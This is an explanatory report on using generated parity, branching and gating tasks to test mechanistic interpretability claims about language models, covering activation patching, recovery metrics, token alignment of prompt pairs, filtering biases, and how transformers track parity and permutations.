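# Parity, branching and gating tasks as tests of mechanistic claims about language models

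## Mechanistic claims and why they are tested on generated tasks

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network produces its outputs. Researchers examine the numbers inside the network and try to work out what it computes. A mechanistic claim is a statement about which internal computation of a model produces a behaviour. Saying that a model can tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones describes only its behaviour. A mechanistic claim about the same model might be that it keeps an odd-or-even flag, updates it at each bit and answers from the last value. This claim could be false even if the model gives every answer correctly.

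*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a fairly strict standard for mechanistic claims. An explanation must identify particular parts of the model, show how they combine to produce the behaviour, predict what happens on new examples and be testable by intervention. It holds only for a stated behaviour and distribution of examples, so a claim about one set of bit strings cannot be assumed to hold for other inputs until someone tests it on them.

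Much of the evidence for mechanistic claims about language models comes from small problems that a program generates, because of how the models work and what the main experiment requires.

### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and a standard function turns these scores into probabilities. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a long list of numbers and pass these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list at every position.

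A layer has two kinds of part. Attention heads move information between positions: each head computes how much weight to give to each token so far and adds a weighted blend of their contents to the current position. A feed-forward block, or MLP, then works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running total, the residual stream, so that (as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) writes it, in slightly different symbols)

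stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes for a given prompt, such as the output of one head or the residual stream at one position after one layer. Unlike the model's weights, they change from prompt to prompt. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can swap one term and leave the others alone.

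A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. The model produces one token at a time and takes its own earlier tokens as input, so it can use one written step to compute the next. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) study a simplified one-layer transformer that combines bits in pairs, writes down the results, combines those in pairs, and continues until one value remains.

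### Answering, representing, using

Papers about a model's reasoning make three kinds of claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the model answers correctly, that a quantity can be read from its activations, and that the model uses that quantity to reach its answer.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, distinguish the three on a problem where all of them are easy to state. They trained small transformers to output the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. The answer is N divided by B^D, rounded down, modulo B. With N = 255, B = 16 and D = 0, it is 15. The formula suggests four steps: raising B to the power D, dividing N by the result, dropping the fraction, and taking the remainder modulo B.

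The transformers got 99.83% of answers right on combinations of number and base that they had not seen in training, which settles the claim that they can do the task. Darade and Thorat then trained probes, small readouts fitted to the model's activations, and recovered B^D and the quotient almost perfectly. This supports the claim that the model represents both quantities, but leaves open whether it computes its answer from the quotient. They then tested one route by which it could do so, and found that it did not compute the answer that way.

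Correct answers are weak evidence about mechanism because several computations can produce them. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) note that accuracy on multi-step problems cannot distinguish real intermediate steps from a shortcut. A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but finding out whether the model uses it takes an intervention, a distinction Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) draw in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) draws the same distinction using the ladder from causal inference, where observing an association and intervening on a variable are separate rungs.

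### Activation patching and the recovery formula

The usual intervention is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in".

1. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the Eiffel Tower prompt and stores its activations.
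2. In the corrupted run, the researcher gives it the Colosseum prompt and records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one chosen activation with the value stored from the clean run. Everything downstream of that point then computes as usual.
4. The researcher measures how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeats the patched run for every other component of interest.

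The measure is usually a logit difference: the logit of the clean prompt's answer minus the logit of the corrupted prompt's answer, here "Paris" minus "Rome". To compare results across prompts, researchers express the movement as a share of the whole gap between the two runs:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The patch raised the logit difference by 1 − (−2) = 3, and the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is 3 − (−2) = 5, so the recovery is 3/5 = 0.6. A recovery of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means it restored the clean value. Recovery can fall outside this range because some components lower the logit difference.

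In this worked case, the patched model prefers "Paris" because its logit difference is above zero. An experimenter who only counted changed answers would record a complete success. A patch that moved the difference from −2 to −0.5 would recover 0.3 but change no answer. This is one reason why Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than accuracy when looking for the parts of a mechanism. Another is that the subtraction cancels the effect of any component that raises both answers' logits equally.

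The measure can give credit to a patch that only breaks the model. If the patch leaves the model with no preference between the two answers, it makes the difference 0, which counts as a recovery of 0.4 with the numbers above. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) guard against this by counting a changed answer only if the two candidate words together still have at least 30% of the model's probability.

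In practice, recovery can be well below 1. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Loop Control-Flow Generation*, a study of how Gemma-2 2B predicts the Python keyword "break", patched five attention heads together and recovered 25.4% of the gap (confidence interval 15.3% to 34.1%). The heads evidently matter, but most of the gap is still unexplained.

Patching also works in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and the two directions can give different results. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component C that becomes active only when both A and B are active. Corrupting A in the clean run deactivates C, but restoring A alone in the corrupted run does not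 activate it, because B still has its corrupted value. Zero recovery is therefore poor evidence that a component plays no part in the behaviour. If either A or B were enough to activate C, restoring A alone would activate C, and corrupting A alone would not deactivate it.

Patching in either direction finds only the parts of the model that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching can locate the components that distinguish the two politicians. It will miss the components that represent that the answer should be a country, because they play the same role in both prompts.

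Results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda compared two methods, replacing the key words with similar ones and adding random noise to the key words' internal representations. On factual questions, the peak effect in GPT-2 XL's MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use, and they recommend replacement. Replacement requires a second prompt of the same length, with a known answer and tokens that line up with those of the first, and a program can generate thousands of such pairs.

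### Parity, branching and gating

The test cases here are generated parity, branching and gating problems. A parity problem is to determine whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A branching problem is to select one of two values depending on a condition. In a gating problem, a control signal determines whether an input overwrites a stored value. In the example below, w means write, i means ignore and r means read.

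| Task | Input | Answer | Input after one change | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 000110 | even | 000111 | odd |
| Branching | If the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise cat. Number: 7 | dog | the same rule. Number: 3 | cat |
| Gating | w 0 i 1 i 0 r | 0 | w 1 i 1 i 0 r | 1 |

The parity string comes from *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026), and the rule about dogs and cats comes from Thavarasa and Sukumar. The gating notation comes from *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023). Liu, Ash and colleagues named their task after the flip-flop, an electronic circuit that stores one bit.

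This report groups the three tasks for convenience. No standard benchmark consists of them, and papers use the same words for different problems. Kim and Suzuki study the parity of an unknown subset of the bits, so the learner also has to discover which bits count. Li and colleagues study the parity of a permutation, which is whether producing it takes an odd or even number of swaps. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) classifies parity as "global readout", together with finding the majority bit and separately from state tracking, although an obvious way to compute parity is to track a state.

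The meaning of "branching" varies just as much. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), it is a jump instruction that sends a program to another line if a stored number is zero or less. The study of "break" mentioned above concerns a model that writes control flow, which is a different skill from executing it. The term "gating" was used earlier in neuroscience, and *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (2024) borrows its tasks from research on human working memory. Two papers that report a result on "gating" may test quite different things, so it helps to look at an example item from each before comparing them.

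### What a generator provides

The first benefit of a generated task is that researchers know an algorithm that solves it. Liang and Pan use a chain of numbers in which each state is the previous state times the next input, plus 1, modulo 50. For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the states are 3, 13 and 16. If a model computes the answer step by step, 13 should appear somewhere in its activations, and the researchers know to look for it. A model may reach 16 some other way, so the algorithm is still a hypothesis about the model. To address this, Li and colleagues wrote down four candidate algorithms for their task and worked out which patching and probing results each would produce before looking at what their trained models did.

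The same program also computes the answer to any altered problem. Changing the 4 to a 6 gives the states 3, 19 and 46, so patching the new middle state into the old run should change the output from 16 to 46. This prediction is much more specific than predicting only that the output will change.

Generated labels are easy to balance. Exactly half of all bit strings of a given length have odd parity, so a model that always answers "even" scores 50%, and so does one that computes the parity of all but one of the bits. Liu and colleagues likewise draw their stored bits at random, with 0 and 1 equally likely. Balance also makes probe scores more informative, because if nine answers in ten were "even", a probe that had learned nothing else could score 90% by always predicting "even".

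Generated tasks let an experimenter adjust the difficulty and look for the point at which a mechanism stops working. In *Reasoning Core* (2026), a suite of problem generators, a single number controls properties such as proof depth or plan length. Liu and colleagues train on strings in which 80% of the instructions are "ignore". They then test on strings with 98%, where the model has to hold a bit for a long time, and on strings with 10%, where writes and reads are close together.

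*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) notes that new items for its tasks are very easy to generate. Li and colleagues generated a million different sequences of 100 permutations and kept a tenth of them for analysis. New items make it harder for a model to succeed from memory, and large numbers of them expose rare errors that a test of a few hundred questions would probably miss.

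All of this assumes that the generator is correct, but generators have bugs. A later paper on the same suite, also called *Reasoning Core* (2026), lists wrong answers found in procedural generators. One task shows four inequalities by default, but only one label in sixteen can be expected to satisfy all of them. Another discards the remainder when dividing whole numbers, so 3 divided by 2 gives 1. A model that reasons correctly about such an item is marked wrong, and a researcher could waste a lot of time looking for the mechanism behind the supposed error.

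### The contrast with ordinary prose

Suppose a language model is asked who is with the baby after reading "Ana's train was late, so Ben opened the shop, although he had promised to stay at home with the baby." A reader might consider where Ben is, whether he broke his promise or took the baby along, and whether anyone else lives in the house. The text doesn't determine which of these quantities a correct computation must include, or in what order. It is also unclear what the answer should be if "late" were changed to "early". A researcher would therefore have to invent both the quantity to probe for and the result to expect from a patch.

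Darade and Thorat say they work with arithmetic because the relations that matter to a task in language are rarely specified precisely enough to define a candidate algorithm. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It places parity among the tasks with fully controllable data and puts word problems in mathematics and logic in a separate class, because their steps are implicit in the meaning of the text.

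Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) had a more practical reason. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, they wanted to find out when a model arrives at its answer during a chain of thought. Their problems look like "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" and come in five levels, which differ in the number of steps, the number of variables that cannot be computed until another is known, and the presence of irrelevant equations. Within a level, every problem has the same format, and only the names, numbers and operators change. Kudo and colleagues could therefore train a separate probe for each token position, with each position corresponding to the same step in all 10,000 training problems. They write that this kind of token-by-token analysis is difficult with natural-language datasets. They also used different arithmetic expressions in the 2,000 test problems than in training,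 so that a probe could not succeed by memorising sums.

They also acknowledge that their problems have little variety of vocabulary and expression, and that only similar work on realistic tasks can establish whether the results carry over. Li and colleagues likewise leave open whether a model that has learned to track permutations of objects uses that mechanism to follow a situation described in words.

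## How a generator makes two prompts line up token by token

Two prompts have token alignment when every position plays the same role in both. Activation patching matches positions by number, so a patch at position 7 can test what the model does with an operand only if position 7 holds an operand in both prompts. If one prompt has a comma there instead, the patch replaces the operand's activation with the comma's, and no hypothesis about arithmetic predicts the effect.

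### An aligned pair and a misaligned one

Short bit strings are easy to align. The two prompts in the parity pair below differ in one bit, and the extra rows show the parity of the bits so far.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | = |
| Parity so far | odd | odd | even | odd | |
| Corrupted prompt | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | = |
| Parity so far | odd | odd | odd | even | |

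The answer is odd for the clean prompt, which contains three ones, and even for the corrupted prompt, which contains two. The bits are separated by spaces because many tokenizers would otherwise merge "1011" into one or two tokens.

Activations depend only on the tokens up to their own position, so positions 1 and 2 have identical activations in the two runs. Patching them must leave the output unchanged, and if it doesn't, the code has a bug. The token at position 4 is 1 in both prompts, so any difference between the runs at that position must come from the changed bit. If the model keeps a running parity, then from some layer onwards position 4 should hold "odd" in the clean run and "even" in the corrupted run. Copying the clean state at that position into the corrupted run should then change the answer from even to odd.

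Suppose an experimenter compares two prompts, "Ann had 5 and lost 2, so she has" and "Annabeth had 5 and lost 4, so she has", to learn how the model uses the number lost. The answers are 3 and 1. The tokenizer keeps "Ann" whole but splits "Annabeth" in two.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | Ann | had | 5 | and | lost | 2 | , | so | she | has | |
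| Second prompt | Ann | abeth | had | 5 | and | lost | 4 | , | so | she | has |

The longer name in the second prompt moves every later token one place to the right. Copying position 7 from the second run into the first replaces the state of a comma with the state of a 4 but leaves the original 2 at position 6, so the model has two candidates for the number lost. Copying in the other direction replaces the state of the 4 with that of the comma. That will probably make the answer wrong, and the experimenter could mistake the error for evidence about how the model subtracts.

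### The recipe

A generator can avoid most such accidents by design and catch the rest with a check. The usual order is this:

1. Choose words for the slots that are single tokens, and test them in context, since a word can tokenize differently after a space. The interpretability benchmark *MIB* (2025) uses the test prompt "I am {name}" to confirm that each name stays whole in all its models.
2. Fix the template, so that the slots always fall in the same places. For its interventions, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) used only five-item lists and sentences with two clauses of the same shape, because more varied inputs would have made the interventions harder to define.
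3. Change one slot. Sometimes a single change takes two tokens, as when "This student" becomes "These students". In *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), where the model looks up a word in a small dictionary inside the prompt, the altered version swaps the requested value with the value of another entry. Both prompts then contain the same words in a different arrangement.
4. Compute both answers with the same program, and confirm that they differ if the experiment needs them to. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, issues a warning when a pair has no such contrast, since patching would then have nothing to restore.
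5. Tokenize both complete prompts, including any chat wrapper. The wrapper for the Granite models inserts a default system prompt that makes the same dictionary problem about 17 tokens longer, according to *Who Asks, Who Answers*. Position numbers from one model family are therefore useless in another.
6. Check the positions. A tokenizer can report which characters each token covers, so the program can find where every slot landed. *Who Asks, Who Answers* rejects a pair unless the prompts have the same number of tokens, differ only inside the two swapped entries and have single-token answers.
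7. Run the model and keep the pairs that it solves.

Some slots can't be restricted to single-token values without changing what is being tested. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), the prompts offer rewards of different sizes after different delays, and the amounts and delays take different numbers of tokens. Restricting them to single tokens would have changed the question, so patching these prompts requires a substitute for token-by-token alignment.

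### Why equal length is not enough

The simplest way to check that two prompts line up is to compare their total token counts. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from damaged prompts, excludes pairs whose counts differ. It patches only prompts with replaced or misspelled words, because deleting words or inserting distracting ones changes the count.

Two prompts can have the same number of tokens and still be misaligned. "Tom paid Annabeth" and "Annabeth paid Tom" contain the same words, so their lengths match, but "Annabeth" takes two tokens, which puts "paid" at position 2 in the first and position 3 in the second. Everything after the second name lines up again, so checking the end of the prompt would not reveal the problem. Misspellings can have the same effect if one misspelled word gains a token and another loses one.

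Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, mainly use five-word openings such as "The teacher near the cars", after which the model should prefer "is" or "are". The partner prompt changes the grammatical number of the subject, here to "The teachers near the cars". They write that "equal total length alone is insufficient", and require each of the five words to end at the same token position in both prompts and the tokens after the subject to be identical. Each answer must add exactly one token without changing how the tokenizer splits the opening. The model must also answer both prompts correctly.

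They added a further condition because of the tool they were studying. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned features, and information can get lost on the way. They therefore kept a pair only if the model behaved almost the same with the rewritten activations as with the originals. Their counts show how much each condition cost:

| Pairs remaining | Gemma-2 9B | Llama-3.1 8B, new sentences |
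|---|---|---|
| Generated | 1,984 | 512 |
| Aligned | counted with the next row | 382 |
| Also answered correctly and rewritten faithfully | 337 | 158 |
| Also passing the checks on alternative feature codes | 252 | 152 |

In the Llama set, alignment removed a quarter of the pairs, and the checks on answers and rewriting removed well over half of the rest. In a small Gemma-2 2B set, 120 of 128 inputs passed alignment. The last step for Gemma-2 9B, from 320 pairs to 252, removed pairs for which an alternative way of computing the features failed to preserve the model's behaviour.

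Rewording the prompts makes the checks harder. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, look for circuits by comparing several paraphrases of the same problem, and they needed a clean and a corrupted version of every paraphrase. Their program stops with an error if a pair breaks any of five rules:

- The paraphrase ends in the same token as the original prompt, so the model makes its prediction at the same point.
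- The key name or number occurs as many times as in the original.
- The clean and corrupted versions differ only where the original pair differed, and by the same values.
- The fixed words do not give away the answer. A template that asks for a person's profession, for instance, contains no profession words.
- The fixed words introduce no outside source, such as a narrator or journalist.

They had the language model Claude draft templates, inspected these by hand and filled the slots with a script. They did not let a model paraphrase each prompt freely because even strong models replace names with pronouns, drop modifiers or reorder phrases, and they judged it infeasible to enforce the rules on such output. This matters to anyone who hopes to move from templates to ordinary prose, because the obstacle was pairing the prompts, not the model's ability to solve reworded problems.

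The five rules also don't cover the number of tokens inside the slot. To enforce the third rule, the program checks that the text before and after the slot matches byte for byte. "Ashgabat, the capital of" and "Thimphu, the capital of" therefore pass even if the two city names take different numbers of tokens, which would put the comma at different positions. Yet *Beyond Patching* states elsewhere that a corrupted prompt must preserve length and tokenization. The fifth rule also conflicts with some of the templates, which place a sentence in a biographer's account or an archival note.

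### What the filters remove

Tokenizers tend to keep frequent strings whole, so single-token fillers are mostly common words. A fixed template removes variation in length and word order. These constraints limit the dataset to short, uniform problems about familiar things before anyone runs the model.

Keeping only the problems that the model solves makes a failed patch easier to interpret. If the model gets an item wrong, a failed patch could mean either that the proposed mechanism is wrong or that the model was not doing the task. Zhang and Nanda did not filter this way and used 145 pairs of factual prompts on which GPT-2 XL was right only 49.0% of the time.

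But the filter can make a mechanism look more general than it is. Suppose a model tracks parity on 60% of pairs and answers from the first bit alone on the other 40%. When a pair changes a later bit, the first-bit rule gives both prompts the same answer, so one must be wrong. A filter that requires two correct answers therefore removes every pair on which the model used that rule. Patching would show the model tracking parity on all the remaining pairs, but on only 60% of the full set. Only the retention rate would reflect the shortcut. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) analyses a related selection effect in tests of written reasoning and predicts that it vanishes as accuracy approaches 100%.

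Many experiments also require a strong signal. For a letter-counting task, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) keeps a pair only if the model's score favours the right answer on the clean prompt and falls by more than 0.5 on the corrupted one. Recovery is a fraction of that fall, so it becomes unstable when the fall is tiny. If the score falls by only 0.1, a stray change of 0.05 looks like a recovery of one half. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had this problem on a task where the small model Pythia-160M had to name a number greater than a given one. Their normalised scores, which should lie between 0 and 1, went above 1.5 and below −0.5, and even random rankings of the components showed the same instability. They attributed this to the small gap between the clean and corrupted runs.

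*What's in a Name?* (2026) examines whether models judge a drug by the form of its name, and compares real names with partly and wholly invented ones. All versions must have the same number of tokens, both in the name and in the whole prompt, and the model's probabilities for the real and wholly invented names must differ by more than 0.1. This threshold selects the items on which changing the name matters most, so the 168 remaining sets can show how the name affects the answer in those cases but are poor evidence of how often it does.

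Filters can also upset a balanced design. For Gemma-2 2B, Zhang, Liu and colleagues generated 32 pairs with a singular second noun and 32 with a plural one. After filtering for one of their comparisons, 11 singular and 21 plural pairs were left. They corrected for this imbalance by giving each grammatical case equal weight in their averages, but reweighting is possible only for recorded properties. Losing pairs also reduces precision. They had planned to measure how often a patch reverses the preference of Gemma-2 9B between "is" and "are". With 252 of 1,984 pairs left, they expected a margin of error of 0.1053, above the required maximum of 0.10, and they stopped that study before measuring anything.

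For the new Llama sentences, they chose the material before looking at its tokenization, did not replace rejected pairs, and reported the count at each stage. If a generator instead keeps drawing until it has a thousand good pairs, its results are still valid for those pairs, but a reader cannot tell whether those pairs make up nine tenths of the task or one tenth.

### What alignment leaves open

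Alignment makes positions comparable, but patching with two well-aligned corruptions can still test different things. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss a prompt in which John and Mary visit a shop and John then gives milk to someone, where the model should answer "Mary". One corruption changes only the second "John" to "Mary". Another swaps all the names, so that the text begins "Mary and John" and Mary gives the milk. The correct answer to both corrupted prompts is "John", but changing only the second "John" moves the answer from the second name mentioned to the first, while swapping all the names leaves it as the second. A component that represents "the second name" would therefore respond only to the first corruption. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes when searching for components and a wide range of changes when testing a complete explanation.

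A model can move information away from the position where it entered. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that begin "the linguist will see the student" and "the actor will see the student", followed by a passive sentence that the model must complete with the person mentioned first. Patching the subject's position changes the answer in early layers, but in late layers the patch must be applied to the final token instead. Although the subject is at the same position in both prompts, an experimenter who patched only that position in a late layer would find little effect and might wrongly conclude that the model ignores the subject.

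The model may also store something other than what the experimenter expects. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), the model has to name the largest number in a prompt. Suppose the clean prompt contains 90 and 60, and the corrupted prompt replaces the 90 with 30, so the answer becomes 60. If the relevant state held the value of the larger number, copying it from the clean run into the corrupted run should make the model answer 90. Instead, patching made the model name the number corresponding to 30, the smaller number in the corrupted prompt. The state evidently marked which operand was larger, and the model then read off the number in that position. The experiment compared the scores of 30 and 60 because a patch that only carried over the clean value could raise the score of 90 but not that of 30.

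A patch can mislead even when it usually gives the predicted answer. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small to judge whether "(A and B) or C" is true, where A, B and C are comparisons between tokens in the prompt. The model was right 99.7% of the time, so they discarded very few inputs when they removed its errors. They proposed that position 77 at layer 7 held the final answer, and patching there gave the predicted result in about 78% of tests. When they sorted the inputs by which ones could exchange states successfully, the largest consistent group consisted mainly of cases where "A and B" was false. The answer in those cases is simply C, so patching can't distinguish a state that holds only C from one that holds the final answer. Such cases made up about three quarters of the generated problems, because each comparison was true half the time.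 They then searched for "A and B" as a separate variable and found a nearly perfect match at position 81 of the same layer.

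## Parity and the tracking of a running state

One way to find the parity of a string of bits is to read it from left to right and keep a flag that starts at 0 and changes at every one. If xₜ is the bit at position t and sₜ is the flag after that bit, the rule is

s₀ = 0 and sₜ = sₜ₋₁ XOR xₜ,

where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The last value of the flag is the answer, with 1 for odd and 0 for even. The string 0 1 1 0 1 has three ones, so the flag ends at 1:

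| Position t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit xₜ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Flag before the bit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag after the bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Parity tests whether a model uses its whole input. If one of the five bits is hidden, the other four don't determine the answer, because a 0 in that position gives one parity and a 1 gives the other. A model can often answer questions about ordinary text from a few informative words, but random bit strings contain no such shortcut. In patching experiments, changing the bit at any position therefore always changes the answer. Changing two bits is a useful control because the edit is larger but the answer stays the same. New input can flip the flag but can't erase the effect of earlier bits, so a mistake at bit 2 still makes the answer at bit 100 wrong.

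Shuffling the bits changes the intermediate flags but not the last one, so a model can compute parity without keeping a flag. It could count the ones and check whether the total is odd, or combine the bits in pairs. In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) found that their transformers took longer to learn parity than a task in which order matters. They suspect that the competing solutions for parity pull the weights in different directions during training.

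### Why one pass is hard and written steps help

A transformer that answers immediately has a fixed number of layers. If each layer updated the flag once, a string of a hundred bits would need about a hundred layers, so a model with fewer layers needs a shallower method. Such methods exist because parity is in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. Learning a method that also works on new inputs is harder. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier findings that transformers learned to count the ones and take the remainder after dividing by two, but then failed on totals that did not appear in training.

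Kim and Suzuki prove a result about learning a harder version of the task, in which the learner must also discover which k of the d bits determine the parity. If 32 of 64 bits do, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets. The parities of any two different subsets agree on exactly half of all strings, so a learner that has found 31 of the 32 relevant bits scores no better than one that has found none.

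This is a serious problem for gradient descent, the standard training method, which improves a model by measuring how a small change in each weight would affect its error. If F bounds the size of the model's gradients and N is the number of possible subsets, the part of the gradient that depends on the true subset has a variance of at most F²/N. When k grows in proportion to d, N grows exponentially, and tiny errors in the gradient can hide that part. Kim and Suzuki show that under the worst such errors, the learner does no better than guessing after any reasonable number of training steps.

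The theorem is narrower than the claim that transformers can't learn parity. A different method, Gaussian elimination, finds the subset from roughly d examples. If every bit counts, as in the five-bit example, there is only one possible subset, so the argument does not apply. In one setting, with a small model and strings of up to 32 bits, Cabannes and colleagues found that answering directly worked better than writing out the steps.

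Intermediate steps make parity easier to learn because the model has to find only two correct inputs at each step, and 64 bits contain just 2,016 pairs. In Kim and Suzuki's model, these pairwise steps form a tree with the answer at the top. During training the model receives the correct result of every earlier step, a method known as teacher forcing. Their one-layer transformer can then learn the parity of any subset in a single gradient update, given somewhat more than d² examples, where d is the number of input bits. The correct pair stands out in the gradient because it always predicts the next value in the tree, while the effects of the wrong pairs cancel out on average.

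They also trained four versions of the model on 100,000 strings of 64 bits to separate the effect of the steps from the effect of feedback on them. One version computed all the steps but received feedback only on its final answer. Its loss stayed at 0.5, which a model gets by always predicting the midpoint between the two answers. A second version received feedback on every step but had to work from its own earlier outputs, including any mistakes. With 32 relevant bits, it improved on the steps but never did better than guessing on the final answer. The version with teacher forcing solved the task, as did one that held back later steps until the earlier ones carried information. Intermediate steps were evidently not enough unless the model also had a way to learn what they should contain.

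### Four ways to track a permutation

Li and colleagues give the most detailed account of how trained transformers track a state in one pass, using permutation problems. The model reads a sequence of rearrangements and predicts the resulting order of the objects. Parity is the case with two objects. A 1 swaps them, a 0 leaves them alone, and the flag records whether they are in their original order. Li and colleagues used three objects, which have 6 possible orders, and five objects, which have 120. With three or more objects, the sequence of rearrangements matters, because swapping and then rotating can give a different result from rotating first.

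The larger problem still contains parity, because each permutation is made of either an odd or an even number of swaps. The parity of the result is the sum of the individual parities modulo 2. A model can therefore rule out half of the possible orders before it computes the right one.

Li and colleagues describe four algorithms that a transformer might use:

- The sequential algorithm applies one permutation per layer, from left to right, so a hundred permutations need about a hundred layers.
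- The parallel algorithm takes a fixed number of layers at any length. For three objects it can track the parity of the swaps and count the rotations modulo 3. Theorists believe that no such method exists for five.
- The associative algorithm combines neighbouring permutations, then neighbouring pairs, then groups of four. A hundred permutations need about seven layers.
- The parity-associative algorithm first computes the parity of the result in a few early layers and then works out the rest by the associative method.

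The paper used prefix patching to tell these mechanisms apart. The clean and corrupted prompts differ only in the first permutation. The researcher picks a layer and copies its clean activations at positions 1 through t into the corrupted run. The patch restores the clean answer only if it covers the position from which later layers take the information about the first permutation.

Suppose there are eight permutations, a₁ to a₈. Under the associative algorithm, position 2 holds the combination of a₁ and a₂ after one layer, position 4 holds the combination of the first four after two layers, and position 8 holds the final result after three. Before the first layer, patching position 1 alone restores the answer. After the first layer, the same patch has no effect, because position 2 already includes a₁ and no later layer reads position 1 again. The table gives the shortest prefix that would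 restore the answer under each algorithm, assuming for simplicity that a parallel computation takes one layer.

| Algorithm | Before layer 1 | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Parallel | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Associative | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Parity-associative, for the parity | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Parity-associative, for the rest | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

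The same numbers are also predictions of at how many of the eight positions a probe should be able to read the order of the objects so far. In the fourth row, the predictions are for the parity of that order.

Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes and found the associative pattern in some and the parity-associative pattern in others. They found no evidence of the sequential or parallel algorithm, even for three objects, where a parallel method would have worked. The patching and probing results agreed on which of the two patterns a model had. Some attention heads in the early layers of parity-associative models attended mainly to odd permutations, which a model must do to count them. In a three-object model of this type, the clearest such head favoured odd permutations at 90.1% of the sequence lengths tested. In an associative model, the highest figure was 3.3%.

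Presenting the same training data in a different order could change which of the two algorithms a model learned. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between them, while Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on language and the parity-associative one if they had not. Training a model on parity first made it more likely to learn the parity-associative algorithm. The associative models usually did better on longer sequences. The parity-associative models stayed accurate on parity at much greater lengths than on the full order, which suggests that the second stage was the weak one.

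Patching can distinguish the two algorithms only when the clean and corrupted answers differ in parity. In that case, a prefix patch in the middle layers of a parity-associative model restores the rest of the state but leaves the parity of the corrupted run in place, so the model gives an answer of the wrong parity. If the parities match, the model has only the rest of the state to correct, and its patching pattern looks like that of an associative model. A generator that happened to produce only same-parity pairs would therefore hide the parity-associative mechanism.

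Probes can also mislead. In some associative models, a linear probe could read the final order of the objects but could not read its parity at any layer. The order determines the parity, so the information was present, but not in a form that a linear probe could read. Li and colleagues also treat all these patterns as necessary but not sufficient conditions for an algorithm. The actual mechanism may have parts that none of the four sketches includes.

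The first stage of the parity-associative algorithm computes parity, so it fully solves the ordinary parity task. These experiments therefore do not support the idea that a transformer updates a flag bit by bit within a single pass. They make a shallow count or a tree of combinations more plausible, although the models studied were solving a larger problem.

### When the model writes its states down

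A chain of thought makes the recursion practical because a model that has just written sₜ₋₁ only has to retrieve xₜ from the prompt and combine the two. In 2024, Cabannes and colleagues showed how a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer could do this, and called the mechanism an iteration head.

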